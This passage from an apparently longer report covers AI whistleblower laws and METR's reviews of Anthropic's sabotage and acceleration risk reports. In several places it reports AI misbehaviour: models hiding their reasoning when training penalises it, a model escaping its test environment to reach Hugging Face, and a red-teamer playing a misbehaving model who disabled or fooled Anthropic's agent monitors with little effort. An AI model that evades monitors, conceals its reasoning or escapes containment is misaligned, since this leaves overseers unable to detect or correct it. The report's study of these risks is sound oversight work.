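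The ranking changes when companies are scored on whether they have said that their contracts cannot block safety reports. On this measure, the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google 7 each. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection, which does not prove that their contracts block safety reports.

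A whistleblowing policy is also a different document from an exit agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have described terms they removed, but AIWI records no company that has published its full current exit documents. People considering jobs at these companies still cannot compare their exit terms.

### How people left in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. Unlike in Kokotajlo's case, this equity had not vested, because Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and its shares began to vest after six. He would have lost it by leaving for any reason. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still owned shares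 in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Neither Coxon nor Anthropic is reported to have said whether he signed an exit agreement, so the terms of any such agreement are unknown. His public warning was mainly about the direction of the industry, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Someone bound by a confidentiality agreement can voice opinions like these much more easily than they can describe a particular incident. Such opinions were not taboo inside Anthropic either. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

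David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is a better test of whether the 2024 reforms lasted. Robinson had worked there for about three and a half years, helped draft its framework for managing severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He resigned in autumn 2026 and called the company's culture broken in an essay in *The Atlantic*. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

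Under the old agreement, a signatory who published such an essay would have risked all their vested shares. Robinson's publication of it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had dropped the clause. But his exit terms are not public either, and he might have refused to sign or accepted the risk, as Kokotajlo did.

Even without a threat, former employees may be unable to sell their vested shares for years. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026, said he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after a stock market listing and a further waiting period. Ho had already publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued, so the delay did not stop him from criticizing OpenAI, and nothing suggests that the company imposed it to punish him. Still, a former employee in his position has a financial reason to avoid harming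 the company.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

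OpenAI denied that it had fired the three safety researchers for raising concerns. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also alleged a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, but did not say what it was. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel records private, but doing so leaves it with most of the evidence. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the firings were justified or retaliatory.

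No public account states what the three signed when they left or what happened to their shares. In 2024 Hilton wrote that the agreements employees signed when joining OpenAI had once allowed the company to take vested equity from anyone it fired for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. He added that OpenAI had recently withdrawn the clause. If the clause had still applied, the three researchers could have lost their shares as well as their jobs because of OpenAI's finding against them.

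## Whistleblower laws that limit what a contract can silence

OpenAI's exit agreements bound the people who signed them, and most signed because they could lose their shares if they refused. A whistleblower statute limits such agreements by making some promises of silence unenforceable, specifying whom a worker may speak to, and making employers liable for retaliation. The federal rule behind the 2024 complaint over OpenAI's agreements already did this for securities violations, but a model can be dangerous without any violation of securities law.

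Suppose a researcher would lose 100 if she were fired, and she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her employer will fire her if she reports a danger. Her expected loss from reporting is 50. If a law gives her a 60 percent chance of recovering 80 in court after being fired, her expected loss falls to 26. If the prospect of a lawsuit also makes her employer half as likely to fire her, her expected loss falls to 13. A colleague in the same position whom the law does not cover still has an expected loss of 50.

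### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. It does not protect contractors, or employees who report dangers that break no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers some of those dangers.

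SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers often keep secret how many operations they used. In January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers. Newer models have probably brought other developers under the law, but a worker may still have to guess whether it applies.

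All employees of a frontier developer may report violations of SB 53, because the general law already protects reports of illegality. Only "covered employees" may also report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law and AI, that definition could cover everyone who works on information security or just a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide.

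The danger also has to be very large. It must come from a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
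- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

A risk of 49 deaths would fall short. So would a cyberattack of any size if a human directed it.

SB 53's rules on honesty may matter more than its definition of catastrophe when a developer conceals a test result. When a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact these documents only where necessary to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material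 they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. An employee who knows that a published summary left out a bad result can therefore report a violation of law without estimating how many deaths the model could cause.

Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. Large developers must run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. But SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. The institute found no requirement that reports to the state be kept anonymous or confidential,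 although SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

Under SB 53, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest worry but little evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

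SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce any contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports. Confidentiality agreements can still restrict other disclosures, including those to the press. An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. The employee can also ask the court to block the punishment temporarily, and the court must consider how the case might frighten colleagues into silence.

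The burden of proof matters because employers rarely say they fired someone for making a report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the firing was unrelated to her concerns. SB 53 would require OpenAI to prove its explanation only if the law covered her report. Child-safety concerns probably do not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so she would need to have reported a violation of some law.

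The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum retaliation fine is 0.002 percent of that revenue, so any real deterrent has to come from lawsuits by workers.

### The EU directive and the AI Office's channel

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects reports of breaches of EU law rather than reports of danger. It covers almost anyone who learned of the breach through work, including employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who have since left. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 172*, calls for the directive to cover breaches of the Act. According to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential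 whistleblowers, the directive has explicitly covered them since August 2, 2026.

The European Union defined a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without being strictly unlawful. People may report reasonable suspicions and attempts at concealment. They may also report breaches at another organization they came into contact with through their work, such as when an evaluator's employee sees something wrong at a developer.

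Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the EU's whistleblower directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. They also say the directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. A researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract can therefore send a report to Brussels but cannot rely on the directive if her employer fires her for it.

Workers may report internally or go straight to a public authority. The directive requires companies and authorities to keep the person's identity confidential, and EU countries must penalize breaches of that duty. Each country decides whether authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified gets the same protection.

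The directive is more explicit than SB 53 about contracts. People who reasonably believed that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach have not violated any secrecy agreement by making it. They can have a lawsuit dismissed on that ground, even one over trade secrets. No contract can waive these rights, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. The directive does not excuse a crime committed to obtain the information.

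If a worker suffers harm at work after making a report, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did. The directive requires countries to provide full compensation and dissuasive penalties but lets them set the amounts.

The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in late November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). People with a professional connection to a model provider can submit reports in any EU language and attach documents (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous. People without such a connection can use a separate complaints form but must identify themselves.

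For the channel's first eight months, people could use it to report breaches of the AI Act anonymously, but the directive did not yet protect them for doing so. AIWI pointed out that anyone whose employer identified them would be protected only if the breach also fell under a law the directive already covered, such as product safety law.

That protection is now in force, but its strength varies by country because a directive takes effect through national laws. Every EU country had adopted such laws by July 2025, though a 2024 Commission report found that several needed to improve their coverage and their protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch wrote when countries had not yet added the AI Act to these laws, and advised that reporting through a national authority would probably give stronger protection than going directly to an EU body.

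### The federal bill and New York's omission

No US federal law is written specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to create one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or security failures that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect them for reporting any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths required.

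The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member of Congress, and people at the employer with authority over the worker or the problem. The institute doubts that SB 53's "federal authority" includes members of Congress, so covering them would be a clear gain for Californians. The bill has no provisions on anonymity and does not protect disclosures to the press.

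A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. Lost pay could be a poor measure of a worker's loss in an industry that pays so much in shares, although the bill also allows compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy". The bill would not pay rewards to whistleblowers.

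The bill forbids contracts from waiving its protections, which apply to "any lawful act" of reporting, but it does not expressly void non-disclosure agreements. A developer might argue that breaking a valid secrecy agreement is not a lawful act. A court could well reject that argument, since accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but the EU wording is less open to this dispute.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will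 have to reintroduce them.

Federal action could also weaken SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections but would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Whistleblower groups warned in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that overriding state laws would remove AI safety standards. Losing those standards would hurt whistleblowers even if California's ban on retaliation survived. If developers no longer had a state duty to publish test results truthfully, an employee who reported a misleading summary might have no violation to cite.

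The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, contains no whistleblower protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original version had a section protecting employees, including contractors and subcontractors, but the final version dropped it. The act regulates frontier developers from January 1, 2027.

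New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to one person. A contractor in New York who believes that a model is dangerous may therefore have more protection than one in California, even though California has a law specifically about AI whistleblowers.

### One concealed result and three people who know

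Suppose a large frontier developer tests a new model and finds that it can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway and leaves the result out of its published summary. Three people know about the result: a safety researcher on the developer's staff, an independent contractor the developer pays to run tests, and someone who works for an outside evaluator and is bound by a non-disclosure agreement with the developer.

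The table shows whether each would be protected from retaliation. The California column assumes that all three work there. The EU column assumes that EU law governs their work and that the concealment breaches the AI Act.

| Who tells whom | California law now | EU directive now | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher tells a regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher tells only the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
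| Contractor tells a regulator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor tells only the developer | No | Yes, if its channel accepts contractors | Yes |
| Evaluator's employee tells a regulator | Only against the evaluator | Yes | Only against the evaluator |
| Evaluator's employee tells only the evaluator | Only against the evaluator | Probably | Only against the evaluator |
| Any of them tells a journalist | No | Under certain conditions | No |

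The researcher has a strong case in California. Her job is to assess catastrophic risks, so she is almost certainly a covered employee, and she can report both the danger and the misleading summary. Any contract clause that barred her from telling the attorney general would be unenforceable.

The contractor may know just as much as an employee but has none of this protection. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the removal of contractors among lawmakers' changes to the bill. The institute suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee, but it is risky to rely on that argument before making a report.

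California's general law should stop an evaluator from firing an employee for telling the attorney general about a violation. But the developer, which does not employ her, can still sue over the non-disclosure agreement or end the evaluator's access. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a report of illegal conduct, but she would have to defend a lawsuit to find out. SB 53 does not specify whose employee a "covered employee" must be, so a lawyer might argue that she is one. However, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, and the institute concludes that evaluation providers receive no protection from retaliation.

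The federal bill leaves a similar gap, because it defines an employer as whoever pays the individual for work. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in a policy analysis also called *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could fail to protect evaluators contracted to test frontier models. If an evaluator's employee tells only her own manager, the information may go no further, because the manager's organization is bound by the same agreement and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects the organization itself.

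The EU directive offers stronger protection here. It removes the employee's liability for breaking the agreement and, where relevant, also protects the organization she works for. It forbids retaliation such as blacklisting and canceling a contract for goods or services, so a developer would probably be breaking the law if it ended an evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's employees reported to the AI Office. This limits the developer's ability to threaten future access, which can pressure an evaluator into accepting a redaction. The protection is weaker if the developer lets the contract expire and chooses someone else, since an evaluator rarely has a right to the next project. Outside certain regulated sectors, the directive also requires internal reporting channels only at companies with 50 or more workers, so a small evaluator may have none.

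A journalist is the riskiest person to tell. Under the directive, any of the three could go public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They could go public immediately if they reasonably believed that the public was in imminent danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation, or that someone might destroy the evidence. A bioweapon finding in a released model seems a good candidate for immediate disclosure, but a court would judge that later, and national laws differ.

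The table would be different if the foreseeable harm were less extreme. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, as one later did. SB 53 would probably not protect a warning to the attorney general if the company had hidden nothing and the employee could not foresee $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. The federal bill would require the employee to show only a reasonable belief that the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

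### What is known about use and trust

No lawsuit or fine under SB 53's whistleblower provisions is publicly known, and no case under the EU directive over a breach of the AI Act is either. The provisions are new, and successful reports may stay confidential. California's attorney general must publish anonymized, aggregated information about covered employees' reports every year from January 1, 2027, which should give the first official figures. EU countries send the Commission annual statistics on reports to their authorities, where available, but the directive does not require them to count AI reports separately.

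SB 53 and the federal bill cover disclosures to only a narrow set of recipients, which does not include the outside safety organizations Mikita Balesni spoke to. His account of why OpenAI fired him is disputed, but even if he is right, those conversations would not by themselves give him a claim under SB 53.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of whether AI workers know about these channels or trust them, which will make the attorney general's figures hard to interpret. Three reports in a year, for example, could mean that developers behave well, or that employees do not believe the state can keep their names secret. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either through notices at work or in writing each year, so many should at least have seen a description of those rights, but they may not be willing to risk their careers by using them.

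### The case against broader protection

The most serious objection to wider protection is that it would expose secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* treats this as a trade-off between useful disclosure and companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets. AI developers also hold information that is dangerous in itself. The researcher in the example might have to show an official the model's explanation of how to make a weapon.

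Supporters reply that these laws mostly direct people to officials, who can receive such material without publishing it. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and EU authorities may use trade secrets only as needed to follow up a report. OnLabor prefers the federal bill to SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while still safeguarding employers' interests. The reply is convincing when reports go to a competent regulator, but less so when they go to an office with no AI specialists. The institute says that California's agencies need access to expertise to evaluate these reports. The reply also does little to justify protecting disclosures to the press, where the objection is strongest.

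An employer might also complain that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague a standard when experts disagree about which AI risks are real. A researcher who lost an internal argument about a model's safety could then take it to the government. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. But those courts have little experience with dangers as new as those from AI. The vagueness also hurts workers, who cannot be sure in advance that a report qualifies. California's threshold looks more precise, but an employee must still judge whether a risk that has never materialized would injure more than 50 people.

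The institute acknowledges that restricting protection to risk staff would make reports better informed, because they would come from the people best placed to judge a danger. That could justify leaving out a developer's sales team, but not contractors and evaluators, because developers often rely on them for safety tests.

Joshua Achiam's worry about the "Right to Warn" letter, that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings, also applies to whistleblower laws. A manager who fears a report to the attorney general may write less down and tell fewer people. The laws reduce this risk by also protecting internal reports, so an employee can raise a problem with the company first. The EU directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and SB 53 lets a developer discipline an employee for unrelated conduct while a retaliation case is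 under way. Still, some managers will probably become more guarded. Leaving contractors and evaluators unprotected does little to prevent this, because a manager who wants to keep a test result quiet has most to fear from employees, who are already protected.

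## METR and Anthropic: reviewing a company's risk reports, with redactions

Whistleblower laws give outside evaluators little protection, so what an evaluator may tell the public about a developer depends mostly on its agreement with that developer. METR and Anthropic have left an unusually full record of how such agreements work. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a separate assessment of how fast the company is improving its models. For that assessment, Anthropic gave METR access to more of its internal data than before, but also removed far more of METR's text.

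METR's earliest work with developers left much less of a record. METR has said that it did this work under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to publish the results, and was not carrying out audits.

### What METR depends on

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It is funded by donations and a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

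AI companies do give METR access to their models and a large amount of free use, which it relies on for its own research and for evaluations. A developer that fell out with METR could make METR's work slower and more expensive, but could not bankrupt it. In the redaction contest described earlier, METR lowers V, the value of future dealings with the developer, by refusing fees, but not to zero.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in the reports they affect. METR also has principles for working with AI companies, and what it calls its transparency approach shaped the November 2026 terms.

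METR also helped to design the system whose output it is reviewing. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it set out the components of "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic has such a policy, and its risk reports grew out of it. METR therefore has some reason to want the system to look workable.

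### October 2025: the first published review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first in the series, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the report practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's scaling policy.

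According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full draft of the report, a version with its planned redactions, a draft review by an internal team, and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny ten assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR published the assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

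One of those answers was wrong, or at least too confident. Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but training that penalizes bad-looking reasoning may teach the model to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

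METR also wanted to check the answers against what employees believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. It asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its scaling policy related to sabotage.

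The redactions in Anthropic's report were fairly small. They covered how the company filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR could compare the full and redacted texts, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements.

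METR thought the redactions were reasonable. It found that only two mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that both should stay secret but asked Anthropic to describe the removed material, and Anthropic did. Readers of the final version know that the estimate exists and that METR has seen it.

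Anthropic checked METR's review before publication because the two had a non-disclosure agreement. They had informally agreed that Anthropic would check the review for leaks of confidential information, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

When it announced the review, METR warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. The details above support that warning, since nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic, METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, and its check on the company's honesty was limited to one interview. The corrected answer about training also depended on Anthropic's honesty. METR's question prompted the correction, but Anthropic did the checking and reported its own error. A developer that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated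 its first answer, and METR would have had little way to find out.

### March 2026: two reviews of one report

Drafts of METR's 2025 review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR's published review listed 3 significant objections and 9 minor ones. Readers learned the totals but could not see most of what Anthropic had fixed, so they could not tell how much of the final report's quality was due to METR.

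METR wrote two reviews of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a draft on February 11, received METR's comments on February 25, and sent a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed both versions and published both reviews on March 12. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor objections that disappeared from the second version. One concerned the core of Anthropic's case. The company had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, and METR objected that earlier stages could produce such goals too.

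Publishing both reviews gives a developer less to gain from submitting a weak first draft. If only the final review were published, Anthropic could submit a poor argument, have METR repair it, and receive a clean result. When both are published, Anthropic still has a reason to fix the problems, but everyone can see that the first draft had them. The likely drawback is that developers will hold back drafts until they are polished, leaving the reviewer less time and influence.

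Anthropic redacted five passages from the public report, and METR read all five. Anthropic labeled four of them intellectual property. METR generally agreed, but pointed out that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR would have described the fifth, labeled "public safety", as partly about operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

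METR's check of the redactions covered only text that Anthropic had written into the report and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR marked some of its objections "resolved by private correspondence" as a result. In one case, METR had wanted more analysis of why the new model refused safety research less often than its predecessors. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately, but the public review does not give the explanation. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in its report.

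METR published some of what it learned privately. For example, Anthropic told it that an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. Afterwards, METR was slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

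Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review and could also veto its publication. It made little use of redaction. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model, and stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail.

Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto harder to use, just as announcing an evaluation in advance makes it harder to suppress. METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto and allow only redactions.

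METR judged the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions to be very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting arguments weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### May 2026: the survey of 16 employees

METR's next review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the risk that a model could do research and development by itself in AI or another risky field. Anthropic rated this risk very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of that ability had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

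METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of the problems were in the design of the survey, which Anthropic had shown METR privately. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1 percent.

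The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey opened with a statement that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants had at first given a more worrying answer. Three thought the replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had already objected in March that following up with only the worried employees might put pressure on them. In the spring, METR asked for details and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said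 this person had clearly been answering a different question, but it had counted the missing answer as a "no".

METR again wrote an original and an updated review. This time it wrote the updated one before Anthropic had changed the report, assuming the company would correct the count and make one smaller change. It promised a further review if the published changes affected its opinion. Without the original review, there would be no record of the miscount or its correction.

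The section contained no marked redactions for METR to judge. It relied heavily on unpublished material, including the survey and the company's internal monitoring of its own pace, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that material. Anthropic still had its veto over METR's review but removed nothing, although the review was METR's most critical up to then. The informal limits on Anthropic's editing therefore held even though the company had some reason to test them.

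Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR faulted Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion, relying mostly on public evidence. Readers who suspect that METR went easy on Anthropic because it depends on the company can check much of that evidence themselves. This kind of check works only for models that are already on sale.

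METR also ran a pilot risk assessment with four developers in early 2026. Around that time, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

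### November 2026: how fast Anthropic is speeding up

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR gathered the evidence and made the argument itself, in a report of about 100 pages, rather than judging Anthropic's argument as it had in the earlier reviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most METR staff on the project came to hold this view, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes some disagreement within the team.

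The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes scores for unreleased models, which METR could identify only by code names such as "Model 2".

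METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees said that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and individuals reporting such gains does not mean that the company as a whole is 12 times as fast.

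METR also listed reasons the estimate might be wrong. It might be too high because the index measures tasks with checkable answers and may exaggerate progress on others. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. The estimate might instead be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress within 12 months. But its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the project, and it was not confident in this finding.

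### What Anthropic showed and what it removed

The access went well beyond that of the earlier reviews. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary, which lists test scores for internal models, years of data on training efficiency, computing budgets, surveys, code statistics, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

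In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It could also freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR's account of these terms, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, doesn't mention a veto.

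| METR's publication | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What Anthropic had removed from it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A check for confidential information, limited by informal understanding | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Redaction, plus a veto over publication | Some detail in one minor objection |
| May 2026 | Redaction, plus a veto over publication | Nothing |
| November 2026 (acceleration assessment) | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

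METR thus seems to have got the change it asked for in March, shortly before redaction began to matter much more. Anthropic made extensive cuts, removing the analysis of what might slow progress down and even the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that this table or other explanations in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. A few redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

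METR had written the missing passages, so it knew exactly how much they mattered and could tell readers. It could not do the same for information Anthropic had never shown it. In its redaction statement, METR gives Anthropic's reason for the cuts but does not endorse it, whereas in 2025 it had called the redactions reasonable. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal for a question this important.

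### Whether the redactions were justified

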